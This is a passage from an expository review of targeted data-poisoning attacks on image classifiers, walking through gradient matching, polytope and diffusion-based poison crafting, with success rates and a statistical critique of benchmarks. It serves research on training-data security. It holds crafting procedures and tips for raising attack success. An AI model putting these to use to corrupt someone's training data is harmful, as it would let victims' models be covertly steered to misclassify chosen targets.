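$$B(\Delta,w)=1-\frac{\nabla A(w)\cdot G_\Delta(w)}{\lVert\nabla A(w)\rVert\;\lVert G_\Delta(w)\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so $B$ ranges from 0 (ideal for the attacker) to 2.

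The attacker trains one surrogate on clean data, or downloads one, and keeps its weights fixed. The attacker then picks $P$ images from the poison class, gives each a random change within the perturbation bound, and adjusts the pixels for 250 steps to reduce $B$, clipping any change that exceeds the bound. Each step also randomly crops, shifts or flips the poisons to prepare them for the victim's augmentation. The attacker runs this optimization from eight random starts and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $B$.

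This formula compares only the direction of the gradients, because their length varies so much during training that no poison could match it throughout. On a ResNet-18, this cosine version succeeded in 91% of trials, while a version that also matched length succeeded in 61%. On very thin networks, the second version did better.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has only two weights, and the mislabelled parrot's gradient at the surrogate's weights is $\nabla A=(3,4)$, which has length 5. Before the chosen dogs are changed, their gradients sum to $(4,-3)$. The dot product is $3\times4+4\times(-3)=0$, so the cosine is 0, and training on these dogs neither helps nor hurts the attacker.

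Now the attacker changes the pixels until the dogs' gradient is $(4,3)$. The dot product is $12+12=24$ and both gradients have length 5, so the cosine is $24/25=0.96$ and $B$ drops from 1 to 0.04.

The victim's other pictures pull on the weights too. Say they contribute $(-2,-1)$, and the learning rate is 0.01.

| | Total gradient | Change in the weights | Approximate change in the attacker's loss |
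|---|---|---|---|
| With the original dogs | (2, −4) | (−0.02, +0.04) | 3 × (−0.02) + 4 × 0.04 = +0.10 |
| With the poisoned dogs | (2, 2) | (−0.02, −0.02) | 3 × (−0.02) + 4 × (−0.02) = −0.14 |

When the victim trains on the original dog pictures, this update makes the network less likely to call the parrot a dog. The same kind of update on the poisoned pictures makes it more likely, even though the victim is only reducing the loss on correctly labelled pictures.

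The gradients change as training changes the weights. If the mislabelled parrot's gradient later becomes $(-4,3)$ while the poisons' gradient is still $(4,3)$, their dot product is $-16+9=-7$ and their cosine is $-0.28$. The poisons would then push the parrot away from "dog". This can happen because the attacker aligned the gradients at only one setting of the weights.

### What the proposition proves

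Geiping and colleagues give a mathematical account of when the attack must work. Let the victim train by plain gradient descent, $w_{k+1}=w_k-\alpha_k\nabla T_\Delta(w_k)$, and let $\gamma_k$ be the angle between the training gradient and the attacker's gradient at step $k$. For a small step,

$$A(w_{k+1})\approx A(w_k)-\alpha_k\,\lVert\nabla A(w_k)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla T_\Delta(w_k)\rVert\cos\gamma_k ,$$

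so the attacker's loss falls whenever the angle is below 90 degrees. A larger step can overshoot, and the proposition limits it. If $S$ bounds how fast the gradient of $A$ can change, the attacker's loss is certain to fall as long as

$$\alpha_k S<\beta\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\lVert\nabla A(w_k)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla T_\Delta(w_k)\rVert}\qquad\text{for some fixed }\beta<1 .$$

Geiping and colleagues invert this fraction in their proposition, but their proof gives the form shown here. If, in addition, $\cos\gamma_k$ stays above some fixed positive number from some step onward, the gradient of the attacker's loss converges to zero.

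Nobody can guarantee that last condition. Geiping and colleagues call it the strongest assumption in the proposition and say that they maximise alignment at one selected set of weights, not at all those that the victim's training will pass through. The proposition also requires the gradient of the whole training loss to line up with the attacker's, while the crafting aligns only the poisons' share of it. The victim also trains on small batches, and at a budget of 1%, a batch of 128 pictures holds between one and two poisons on average, while many batches hold none. Even the conclusion is weaker than it may sound, since a gradient of zero means only that the attacker's loss has stopped changing, which doesn't have to happen at a point where the network labels the target "dog".

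The evidence that alignment carries over is empirical. Geiping and colleagues tracked the average cosine between the attacker's gradient and the victim's batch gradients while training a ResNet-18. On clean data it was positive at first and then turned negative, so normal training works against the attacker. On poisoned data it stayed positive throughout. This is the behaviour the attack needs, although it was measured on one architecture and the proposition does not predict it.

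### The comparison on CIFAR-10

To compare the attacks fairly, Geiping and colleagues tested the objectives of feature collision and bullseye polytope within their own procedure, which used one surrogate model and random crops during crafting. They ran the full version of MetaPoison, with 24 surrogates. The attacks could poison 1% of CIFAR-10, and the victim models were trained from scratch with augmentation. Each success rate is an average over ten randomly chosen cases, with eight victim models per case.

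| Attack | 18-layer ResNet, perturbation bound 16 | 6-layer network, perturbation bound 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% | 86.25% |
| MetaPoison | 42.5% | 35% (at a bound of 16) |
| Bullseye polytope | 3.75% | 78.75% |
| Feature collision | 1.25% | 52.5% |

On the ResNet, the gap between gradient matching and the other attacks is far too large to be chance, even with ten cases. The standard errors are about 4 points for gradient matching and 8 for MetaPoison. On the small network, however, attacks designed for frozen features did well against victims that started from random weights, at a bound of 32 instead of the usual 8. A shallow network may learn much the same features every time it trains, which would give the attacker stable features to aim at. Feature collision therefore fails from scratch on deep networks and under the conditions Huang and colleagues tested, but not in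 every case.

The bound of 16 also matters. With a bound of 8, gradient matching succeeded against a ResNet-18 in 45% of trials on the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues.

Poisoning 1% of the training data works best against a single target image. When Geiping and colleagues used the same 1% to target several unrelated images, the success rate per image fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. Accuracy on all other images changed by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

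### Poisoning ImageNet

Gradient matching is best known for its result on ImageNet, where it succeeded against a newly trained ResNet-18 in 80% of cases with a budget of 0.05% and a perturbation bound of 8. That budget is about 640 images, roughly half of the poison class. Geiping and colleagues also report success at 0.1% and a bound of 16 against other common networks, including ResNet-50 and MobileNet-v2.

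The 80% on ImageNet is eight cases out of ten, with a standard error of about 13 points. Geiping and colleagues tested only ten combinations of target image and poison class, with one victim model for each, because every trial meant training a full ImageNet classifier. They drew the combinations at random rather than picking easy pairs, and some were far-fetched (an orange labelled "radiator", a burrito labelled "plunger"). They advise other researchers to draw new cases, and more of them, if they have the computing power.

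They also tested what happens when only some of the poisons reach the victim, as when a bot collects 300 of 1,000 posted pictures. With half of the victim's data removed at random, poisons included, the attack succeeded in all five runs, and with 70% removed it succeeded in three of five. When the surrogate had also seen only part of the data, the attack succeeded in four of five runs with half removed and three of five with 70% removed. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but the attack evidently often still works when many of its poisons are missing.

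### Computing cost

Gradient matching is more practical than MetaPoison because it needs much less computation. It computes on only the poisons, not the whole training set, and uses one surrogate model instead of 24. For ImageNet, the attacker can download a public pretrained network instead of training a classifier. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet in under four hours on one graphics processor (GPU). They did not run MetaPoison on ImageNet, but estimated that it would need more than 500 GPU-days, about 3,000 times as much. They based this on the number of training passes MetaPoison requires, which they put at nearly 8,900.

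On CIFAR-10, the difference in computing time hardly matters to a determined attacker. Huang and colleagues report that crafting 500 poisons takes about six GPU-hours, or five if the attacker already has trained surrogates. The attacker's main difficulty on small data sets is therefore getting access to the training set. On large data sets, gradient matching removed a computational obstacle that had incidentally protected victims.

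The downloaded surrogate had an advantage because it was trained on the same ImageNet pictures that the victim was about to use. The attacker therefore knew the victim's clean data almost exactly. An attacker who poisons a private collection would have to use a less closely matched surrogate.

### Two tests on Google's service

Both teams tested their poisons on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on a customer's pictures without revealing its architecture or training recipe. Of the victims in this work, it is the closest to a real black-box one.

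Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisoned dog images crafted on a ResNet20, and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. At a budget of 0.5%, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded, or about four of the 20. Geiping and colleagues uploaded ImageNet, cut to at most 950 pictures per class to fit the service's limit, with a budget of 0.1% and a looser perturbation bound of 32. They trained the service's model five times with a single target, an otter that the attack was meant to have classified as a Labrador retriever. "Labrador retriever" was the top answer in one run and among the top five in all five, but the top-five result is a weaker test because a Labrador is not an absurd guess for an otter.

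Poisons crafted without any knowledge of the service worked on it about one time in five or six. This supports a narrower claim than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that poisoning is a credible threat to real systems. A failed attack does the attacker little harm because nobody notices it, but these are poor odds for someone who needs one particular bag to pass on one particular day.

### Smaller budgets with generated pictures

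Gradient matching needs several hundred poisoned images. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) re-ran it on CIFAR-10 and found that it succeeded in 0% of cases with 25 poisons and 20% with 50. They suspected that the choice of starting images explained the low success rates. Earlier attackers altered randomly chosen dog images from the training set, but some dog images are much easier to turn into poisons than others.

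Souri and colleagues' remedy is to generate the dog pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. At each step, they nudge the picture toward what a classifier classifies as the poison class and, very weakly, toward a low gradient-matching loss. The result looks like an ordinary dog but already has a gradient close to the one the attacker wants. They then run gradient matching on these pictures as usual, produce more poisons than they need and keep those with the lowest loss. The victims were ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with random crops and flips.

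| Training set | Poisons | Perturbation bound | Gradient matching | With generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 (0.05%) | 16 | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 (0.1%) | 16 | 20% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 (0.1%) | 12 | 0% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 (0.1%) | 8 | 0% | 10% |
| ImageNet | 50 (0.004%) | 8 | 0% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 100 (0.008%) | 8 | 10% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 50 (0.004%) | 16 | 0% | 50% |
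| ImageNet | 100 (0.008%) | 16 | 20% | 80% |

Each figure is an average over ten pairs of target image and poison class, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. But the generated pictures did better in all eight rows, and chance is unlikely to explain a tenfold cut in the number of poisons. An outsider could also poison 0.008% of a training set. Han and colleagues cite a finding that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two very large collections of web images, by buying expired web addresses that the collections still linked to.

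The attack does change what the perturbation bound measures. A bound of 16 normally limits how far a poison can differ from a real photograph. Here it limits the difference from a generated picture that the attacker has already adapted to the attack without any pixel limit. Souri and colleagues show that the generated pictures take on the colours of the target image. In their test, human annotators sorted 500 generated pictures into the ten CIFAR-10 classes with 96.8% accuracy, against 93% for 500 real ones. This shows that the labels are correct, at least before the final alteration. The test didn't measure whether someone who looked at 50 of the pictures together would find the colours strange.

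The attacker also needs far more computing power than a laptop has. Souri and colleagues list as limitations that the attacker needs a diffusion model trained on the same kind of data, that training it takes all or most of the victim's training set, and that generating surplus poisons and discarding them takes a lot of computation. They ask whether a general-purpose image generator with a suitable prompt could replace the specially trained model. If it could, the attacker would avoid the main expense, and image generators have become much better and cheaper since 2024.

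More recent studies have mostly used the existing attacks to ask other questions. Xu and colleagues give 1% as a typical budget, and Han and colleagues test their defence on gradient matching. Rosser and colleagues used less, about 0.2% of the data. But the effect generally shrank when they repeated more than the last pass of training, because the victim model had more time to recover. They say there is no good evidence yet that their attack would survive a complete training run.

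## The case that reported success does not survive standardized tests

Schwarzschild and colleagues list how the test conditions differed between the teams that built these attacks. In the original tests of feature collision, the victim networks were trained without data augmentation and without normalization, which rescales pixel values so that every colour channel has the same average and spread. Zhu and colleagues normalized the data for convex polytope but left out augmentation. Both teams trained with Adam, a standard rule for turning gradients into weight updates, although most people who train image networks use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. They ran 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same pretrained networks. Zhu and colleagues also compared the two attacks unequally, because they bounded the perturbations for convex polytope but not for feature collision.

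In a survey of 28 organisations, respondents feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the published success rates would hold up in conditions closer to those of a real victim.

### Changing one condition at a time

They first rebuilt each attack's original test as faithfully as they could, then changed one condition and ran it again. For each trial, they randomly chose one of ten trained copies of the network, a target image, a poison class and the images to alter. They ran 100 trials per condition to balance precision against the computation needed to train a classifier each time.

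In the rebuilt test of feature collision, the attacker uses a small AlexNet to make 50 poisons, each with a 30% overlay of the target image. The victim then trains all layers of that same AlexNet for 20 more passes through CIFAR-10. In the convex polytope test, the attacker places 5 poisons among 500 images, with a perturbation bound of 25.5, and has a copy of the victim's frozen ResNet-18. The victim fits a new final layer to that network.

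Feature collision succeeded in 92% of these trials and convex polytope in 88%. The original papers reported well below that, about 60% for feature collision with 50 poisons and about half for convex polytope against most victims. Convex polytope did worse in Zhu and colleagues' tests because the attacker did not have the victim's weights. The reason for feature collision's higher rate here is less clear, though the victim trained on the poisons for twice as many passes. The declines below therefore start from conditions unusually favourable to the attacker.

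| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, rebuilt | 92% | 88% |
| Normalization and augmentation, with Adam | 42% | 37% |
| Normalization and augmentation, with SGD | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% (already a ResNet-18) |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Network pretrained on different data | 16% | 100% |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
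| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% |

The standard error of each rate is at most 5 percentage points, so most of the declines are far too large to be chance.

The change to the training recipe is the most important, because a victim would make it to improve accuracy even without having heard of poisoning. Schwarzschild and colleagues added normalization, random crops and flips to the pretraining. With these and SGD, accuracy on clean test images rises from 74% to 86% for the small AlexNet and from 87% to 95% for a ResNet-18. The same steps cut feature collision's success rate nearly in half and convex polytope's to about a seventh of its earlier value.

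Schwarzschild and colleagues also say that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. For these two attacks, their results support this only for convex polytope, whose success rate fell from 37% with Adam to 12% with SGD. The success rate of feature collision rose from 42% to 51%, a difference that chance could produce.

The choice of network mattered most to feature collision, which succeeded 4% of the time against a ResNet-18. This supports Shafahi and colleagues' suspicion that the attack relied partly on the limits of a small network. It also means their attack on a victim who trains every layer worked against a kind of network that few real victims would choose.

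A perturbation bound of 8 had a similar effect on feature collision, probably because it rules out the overlay. Convex polytope lost only 8 points under the same bound, about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that every attack became significantly less effective under the tighter bound, which overstates the effect on convex polytope.

### The change that helped the attacker

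The convex polytope attack succeeded in every trial when the victim's network had been pretrained on a different dataset. In the original tests, the victim fine-tuned on pictures from the same dataset that had trained the network, which is not how people normally use a pretrained network. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes, and fitted its final layer to CIFAR-10 pictures. They don't explain why the success rate rose from 88% to 100%. One plausible reason is that a network already trained on frogs and ships keeps them in tight, separate groups, while a network that never learned those classes spreads them out, so the target starts closer to the poison class.

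Feature collision fell from 92% to 16% in the same test, although Schwarzschild and colleagues state that the attacks designed for fine-tuning do better on such a network. Both can be true because the test also replaced the AlexNet with a ResNet-18, against which feature collision had managed 4%, so 16% is an improvement for that architecture. Because two conditions changed at once, the drop from 92% doesn't show whether the data overlap had helped the attacker.

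This weakens the simple version of the argument, in which every step toward realism makes the attack harder. The tighter bound barely affected convex polytope, and realistic pretraining helped it. A better training recipe reduced its success, as did not having the victim's network, which is the most important obstacle in practice. Mirroring the target image, a rough stand-in for a second photograph of the same object, more than halved its success.

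The experiments also change the victim's conditions without letting the attacker adapt. A real attacker could, for instance, craft poisons on several networks at once, which Schwarzschild and colleagues found to help against an unknown network. Their table shows how fragile the published recipes were, but it is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do with the same ideas.

### One test for every attack

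Changing one condition at a time doesn't show what happens when a victim does several sensible things together. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that anyone can run on a new attack. It tests every attack on the same 100 randomly drawn combinations of target image and base pictures, with a perturbation bound of 8, so differences between attacks can't come from some having easier targets.

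In the fine-tuning test, the victim has 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 250 per class, and 25 of the 2,500 are poisons. The victim freezes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new final layer for 40 passes over the data. Fine-tuning makes sense here because a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on those pictures reaches only 60% accuracy, while the pretrained one reaches 80%. The attacker crafts the poisons on one ResNet-18. The victim uses the same network in the white-box version and a VGG11 or MobileNetV2 in the black-box version.

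In the other main test, the victim trains a model from scratch for 200 epochs on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of which are poisons, using SGD with normalization and data augmentation. The attacker again crafts the poisons on a ResNet-18, and Schwarzschild and colleagues train one victim model of each architecture per case.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Frozen features, white-box | Frozen features, black-box | From scratch, ResNet-18 | From scratch, MobileNetV2 | From scratch, VGG11 |
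|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 16% | 3.5% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex polytope | 24% | 4.5% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 45% | 25% | 8% |

The three older attacks succeed in under 3% of trials on average against victims trained from scratch, which is consistent with their design, since all three target fixed positions in feature space. Convex polytope had succeeded in 80% of trials under the tighter bound alone and in 100% with realistic pretraining alone. Under the benchmark's combined conditions it succeeded in only 24%, even when the attacker had the victim's network.

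Some of these success rates are about what an unpoisoned classifier would produce by chance. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch mislabels about 5% of clean test pictures. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, a random target would get the attacker's label in about 0.6% of trials without any poison. The fine-tuned networks in the black-box test mislabel 20% to 25% of clean pictures, so the attacker would succeed by chance in roughly 2.5% of trials. Feature collision succeeded in 7 of 200 trials there (3.5%), when about 5 successes would be expected without poison. On this evidence, feature collision with 25 poisons achieves almost nothing when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network.

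Bullseye polytope is the only older attack that still does well in standardized tests. Its 85% white-box success rate, under conditions its inventors did not choose, supports the claim that a victim who freezes a well-known public network is vulnerable, but only to an attacker who has that network.

The 2020 version of Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark also had an intermediate case, in which the victim used a second ResNet-18 trained separately on the same data. Feature collision and convex polytope each succeeded in 7% of trials there, down from 16% and 24% when the attacker had the victim's own network. The benchmark also tested end-to-end fine-tuning. When the attacker had the victim's starting weights, feature collision succeeded in 4% of trials and convex polytope in 17%.

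The benchmark's project page lists no score for MetaPoison, so the case against attacks on models trained from scratch is incomplete. A standardized run would have shown how much of MetaPoison's success depended on training without augmentation or weight decay.

### A different picture on TinyImageNet

Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the tests on TinyImageNet. For fine-tuning they used networks pretrained on half of the classes.

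| Attack on TinyImageNet | Frozen features, white-box | Frozen features, black-box | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 32% |

Here bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and scored higher than gradient matching, although it had failed on CIFAR-10 when the victim trained from scratch. The from-scratch column has only 25 trials per attack, so the two scores are 11 successes and 8. The standard error of the difference is about 14 points, so the ranking could easily reverse in another run. The gap between 44% and bullseye polytope's own 3% or less on CIFAR-10 is much too large to attribute to the small sample.

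Xu and colleagues (2026) later found the same thing in their own runs on TinyImageNet. With a VGG16 trained from scratch and a poison budget of 0.05%, bullseye polytope succeeded in 34% to 75% of trials, depending on the group of target images and the poison class. The targets all came from one class, so the range may not hold for other classes, but the result makes it unlikely that the benchmark finding was a fluke.

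It is unclear why the attack works on TinyImageNet. The VGG16 networks classify fewer than 60% of its clean test pictures correctly, and each class has few clean pictures to help keep a target correctly classified. Many targets are probably easy to misclassify even before any poison is added. If that is the reason, the standardized CIFAR-10 scores understate the danger to victims with hard tasks and little data.

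### Scores that disagree

The benchmark is meant to establish what each attack can do, but the project page that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues maintain lists different scores from the paper's appendix for some of the same tests.

| Test | Paper's appendix | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Convex polytope after normalization, augmentation and SGD | 12% | 19.09% (main text) |
| Feature collision, CIFAR-10, white-box and black-box | 16% and 3.5% | 22% and 7% (project page) |
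| Convex polytope, CIFAR-10, white-box and black-box | 24% and 4.5% | 33% and 7% (project page) |
| Feature collision, TinyImageNet, black-box | 2% | 32% (project page) |
| Network trained from scratch on TinyImageNet | VGG16 | VGG11 (project page) |

A run of 100 trials can only give whole percentages, so the 19.09% cannot come from one. It matches 21 successes in 110 trials, so it may be left over from an earlier run. Either figure is far below 88%.

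The differing CIFAR-10 scores probably come from two runs of the same test. In a separate experiment on training-set size, Schwarzschild and colleagues again put 25 poisons among 2,500 pictures, and the appendix gives scores of 22% and 33%, the same as the white-box figures on the project page. Chance can produce gaps of 6 and 9 points over 100 trials, so repeating a standardized test can change a score by a third.

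Only the TinyImageNet figure would change the argument. If it were 32%, feature collision would be by far the best attack on an unknown network, with three times the success rate of bullseye polytope. The appendix gives 2% with a margin of 5 points, which Schwarzschild and colleagues assign whenever an attack has fewer than five successes or failures. A score of 32% would have had a margin of 4.7 points, so the 32% on the project page most likely contains a stray digit.

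The page also lists the wrong average, 2.67%, for one of the two backdoor attacks. The attack's scores of 0%, 4% and 1% average 1.67%. Geiping and colleagues copied the wrong figure into their own comparison.

### Gradient matching at 90% and at 45%

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, gradient matching succeeds against a ResNet-18 in 90% of trials in Geiping and colleagues' comparison, but in 45% on the benchmark. The two figures are compatible because the test conditions differ in several ways.

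The most important difference is the perturbation bound, which was 16 in the first case and 8 in the second. Other experiments by Geiping and colleagues suggest that the smaller bound makes the attack harder. With a bound of 16, a surrogate trained for only 20 passes through the training data could be good enough for crafting the poisons. With a bound of 8, the attack kept improving as the surrogate trained for longer.

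The 90% figure also comes from only ten target images, while the 45% figure comes from 100. Geiping and colleagues write that poisoning is volatile, that some target images are easier than others, and that testing every combination is infeasible. A sample of ten could by luck include few difficult targets.

However, luck alone is an unlikely explanation. If the true success rate at a bound of 16 were also 45%, nine or more of ten randomly chosen cases would succeed in only about one of every 220 samples. This calculation assumes that each case either always succeeds or always fails, which makes the variation due to chance as large as possible.

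Geiping and colleagues also trained their victims for 40 passes, to about 92% accuracy on clean pictures, while the benchmark trains its victims for 200 passes, which brings a ResNet-18 to about 95%. This may explain some of the gap, since victims that generalise better seem to be harder to poison in the one-change experiments.

Geiping and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves and also got 45% on the ResNet-18 and 8% on VGG11. On MobileNetV2 they got 36%, compared with 25% on the project page. That gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. When they crafted the poisons on a mixture of all three architectures, the score on VGG11 rose from 8% to 35%. The standard test uses a single surrogate, so it does not capture this gain.

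For an attacker who must keep every pixel within 8 of the original, 45% is the better estimate because it is based on ten times as many target images. It is also much higher than any rate the older attacks achieved against victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and it was measured with the same victims, bound and 100 cases. Under uniform testing, feature collision and convex polytope lost nearly all of their reported success, while gradient matching kept about half.

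### How far the verdict goes

In the 2020 version of their paper, Schwarzschild and colleagues call the impressive results of poisoning attacks "in large part, artifacts of inconsistent experimental design" and say that existing methods fail in realistic settings. None of the attacks they had tested by then achieved significant success against a victim trained from scratch. They warned that stronger methods would come, and gradient matching appeared within months. In the milder abstract of the version published in 2021, they say it remains unclear how dangerous poisoning is, because nobody had tested the methods in consistent or realistic settings.

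The paper concludes that many of the methods do not pose a practical threat, but that some recent ones are cause for concern. People who cite it as proof that poisoning is harmless leave out the second finding, which the scores support. An attacker with a copy of the victim's frozen network succeeded 85% of the time using bullseye polytope, and an attacker who had only the right architecture succeeded 45% of the time using gradient matching.

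The first half of this case is well supported for the attacks it covers, though the word "practical" is open to question. The benchmark fixes the budget at 1% of the training pictures, but its success rates don't show whether an outsider could place that many. Schwarzschild and colleagues doubt it, because image searches return only a few pictures from any one source. If they are right, even the surviving scores are higher than an attacker would achieve in practice. The scores could also be too low, because the bound of 8 is a convention borrowed from research on evasion attacks. Nobody has shown that a person sorting thousands of pictures would notice a change of 16, and the best attack does far better at that bound.

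The fixed list of 100 cases makes comparisons fair, but the cases are public, so the designers of a new attack can tune it to do well on those pictures. Schwarzschild and colleagues require anyone who wants a place on the leaderboard to publish all 100 sets of poisons, which lets others check a score but does not prevent this tuning.

Researchers still build on the benchmark but loosen it. In 2026, Han and colleagues kept its 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 but added looser perturbation bounds and ran a fifth as many trials. Xu and colleagues took their attacks from the benchmark's collection but left out convex polytope because a single attack took more than an hour on their hardware, compared with 40 seconds for feature collision. They studied only attackers who know the victim's data and training scheme, citing the benchmark's low black-box scores. They criticize the benchmark for choosing targets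 at random, which they say mixes images that are easy to attack with images that are hard.

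## The case that the cost depends mainly on which image is targeted

Xu and colleagues argue that a single success rate leaves out most of what an attacker would want to know. Their 900 gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes had an average success rate of 78.94%, but 528 of them (58.67%) succeeded every time and 157 (17.44%) succeeded less than 40% of the time.

Luck in the victims' training can't produce a spread like that. Xu and colleagues train eight victims per attack. If every attack had the same 78.94% chance against each victim, about 15% of attacks would succeed against all eight, and only about 1% would succeed against three or fewer. Luck in making the poisons is also an unlikely cause if gradient matching behaves like MetaPoison, where six separately crafted sets of poisons for one target bird performed almost identically. So most of the variation must come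 from the target image and the wrong label the attacker wants for it.

Xu and colleagues go further and try to predict which targets are easy from clean models alone, without running an attack.

### How often clean models get the picture right

Their main measure is ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA. Train $R$ models on clean data from different random starts, for $K$ passes each, and after every pass check whether the model gives the target its correct label. EPA is the share of checks that come out right:

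$$\mathrm{EPA}(x^t)=\frac{1}{RK}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\big[\text{model } r \text{ labels } x^t \text{ as } y^t \text{ after pass } k\big].$$

Suppose three models train for five passes, which gives 15 checks per picture. The models classify one parrot photograph correctly in 14 checks, so its EPA is 14/15, or 0.93. They misclassify a second parrot as a frog for the first three passes and get it right only in the last two, so its EPA is 6/15, or 0.40. All three finished models label both parrots correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish the two pictures. Xu and colleagues expect the second to be easier to poison because the models took longer to learn its label.

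To test this, they took the 50 test pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each CIFAR-10 class. They attacked each picture with gradient matching for all nine wrong labels and trained eight ResNet-18 victims from scratch for each attack, for 72,000 runs in total. For airplanes, the attack succeeded in 47.28% of runs against high-EPA pictures and 93.83% against low-EPA ones. It also succeeded less often against high-EPA pictures in the other classes.

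They also varied the poison budget in two smaller experiments, one that used only dogs as targets and one that used the ten test pictures with the highest EPA and the ten with the lowest.

| Poison budget | High-EPA dogs | Low-EPA dogs | Ten highest-EPA pictures | Ten lowest-EPA pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% | not run | 70.0% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% | not run | 97.5% |
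| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% | not run | 97.5% |
| 0.75% | 96.3% | 100% | not run | 95.0% |
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 63.8% | 100% |
| 1.5% | not run | not run | 70.0% | not run |
| 2% | not run | not run | 77.5% | not run |
| 3% | not run | not run | 71.3% | not run |
| 5% | not run | not run | 72.5% | not run |

With a poisoning budget of 1%, the attack works on nearly every dog, so there is little difference in vulnerability for EPA to predict. That difference grows as the budget shrinks, and at 0.1% the easy dogs are about two and a half times as vulnerable as the hard ones.

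The strongest evidence for this view is in the right-hand columns. Fifty poisons (0.1%) did about as well against the easiest images as 2,500 (5%, or half of the poison class) did against the hardest. On these figures, the choice of target can change the number of poisons needed for a given success rate fifty-fold.

Xu and colleagues conclude that difficulty is largely intrinsic to the target and that a larger budget cannot fully make up for it. The plateau near 70% fits that conclusion, but it comes from only ten pictures. If gradient matching fails on two or three of them at every budget, the average will stay near 70% however many poisons the attacker adds. The experiment also varied only the number of poisons. A looser perturbation bound, more surrogates or better starting pictures might let the attack succeed on the difficult targets, and the generated pictures of Souri and colleagues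 greatly increased gradient matching's success at a fixed budget. The difficulty is therefore better described as intrinsic to the target for this particular attack.

### A price for each wrong label

EPA gives a picture the same score whichever wrong label the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues add two measures that depend on the label.

The poisoning distance $\delta$ starts from a clean model with weights $w_c$ and asks how large a single training step on the mislabelled target would have to be to change the model's answer:

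$$\delta=\text{the smallest } m \text{ for which weights } \; w_c-m\,\nabla_w\ell(x^t,y^{\text{adv}};w_c)\; \text{ label } x^t \text{ as } y^{\text{adv}}.$$

A computer finds $m$ by repeated halving, to a precision of 0.0001. If "dog" trails "bird" by 6 points on the parrot, and every 0.01 of $m$ closes the gap by half a point, then $\delta$ is 0.12. In effect, $\delta$ is the learning rate at which one update on the mislabelled parrot would close the gap. The weights move by $\delta$ times the length of the gradient, which differs between pictures, so $\delta$ is not strictly a distance.

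The second measure estimates how many poisons it would take to hold the model at those shifted weights. It comes from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, who studied attacks on overall accuracy. They asked which weights an attacker can make a victim arrive at by adding data. Training can come to rest at a set of weights only if the pulls of all the training pictures cancel there. For the final layer, this implies a condition on one number per picture,

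$$q=\sum_{k=1}^{c}p_k h_k-h_y ,$$

where $c$ is the number of classes, $h_k$ is the model's score for label $k$, $p_k$ is the probability it gives that label, and $h_y$ is the score of the picture's own label. At a resting point, $q$ must average zero over all the training data.

No picture can push $q$ very far down. Whatever its pixels and label, $q\ge -u$, where $u$ is the solution of $u\,e^{u}=(c-1)/e$. For ten classes, $u$ is about 1.10. If the clean pictures average $\bar q>0$ at the weights the attacker wants, the poisons have to cancel that surplus, and each can cancel at most $u$. The attacker therefore needs at least

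$$\tau=\max\{\bar q/u,\;0\}$$

poisons per clean picture. With $\bar q=0.0022$ and ten classes, $\tau$ is 0.002, or 100 poisons for 50,000 clean pictures.

$\tau$ is a shaky lower bound on the number of poisons an attack needs, because it applies to only one set of weights, the one at the end of a straight step of length $\delta$. Many other weights would also make the network call the parrot a dog, and some of them may need fewer poisons. But the bound also assumes the attacker can use any picture with any label, so an attacker who must keep labels correct and pixel changes small may need many more. Lu and colleagues found that poisoning simple linear classifiers starts to work once the budget crosses the threshold. For neural networks, crossing it is necessary but not sufficient.

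Both measures did fairly well at comparing wrong labels. For each of the ten target classes, Xu and colleagues identified the poison classes with the lowest and highest average success. The class with the lowest success should have the larger $\delta$ and $\tau$. Each measure got eight of the ten comparisons right, which random guessing would match or beat about once in 18 tries. Both were wrong for the horse class. Average values of $\tau$ ranged from 0.04% to 0.34% of the data, well under the 1% that attackers usually get, but the standard deviation exceeded the average in every case.

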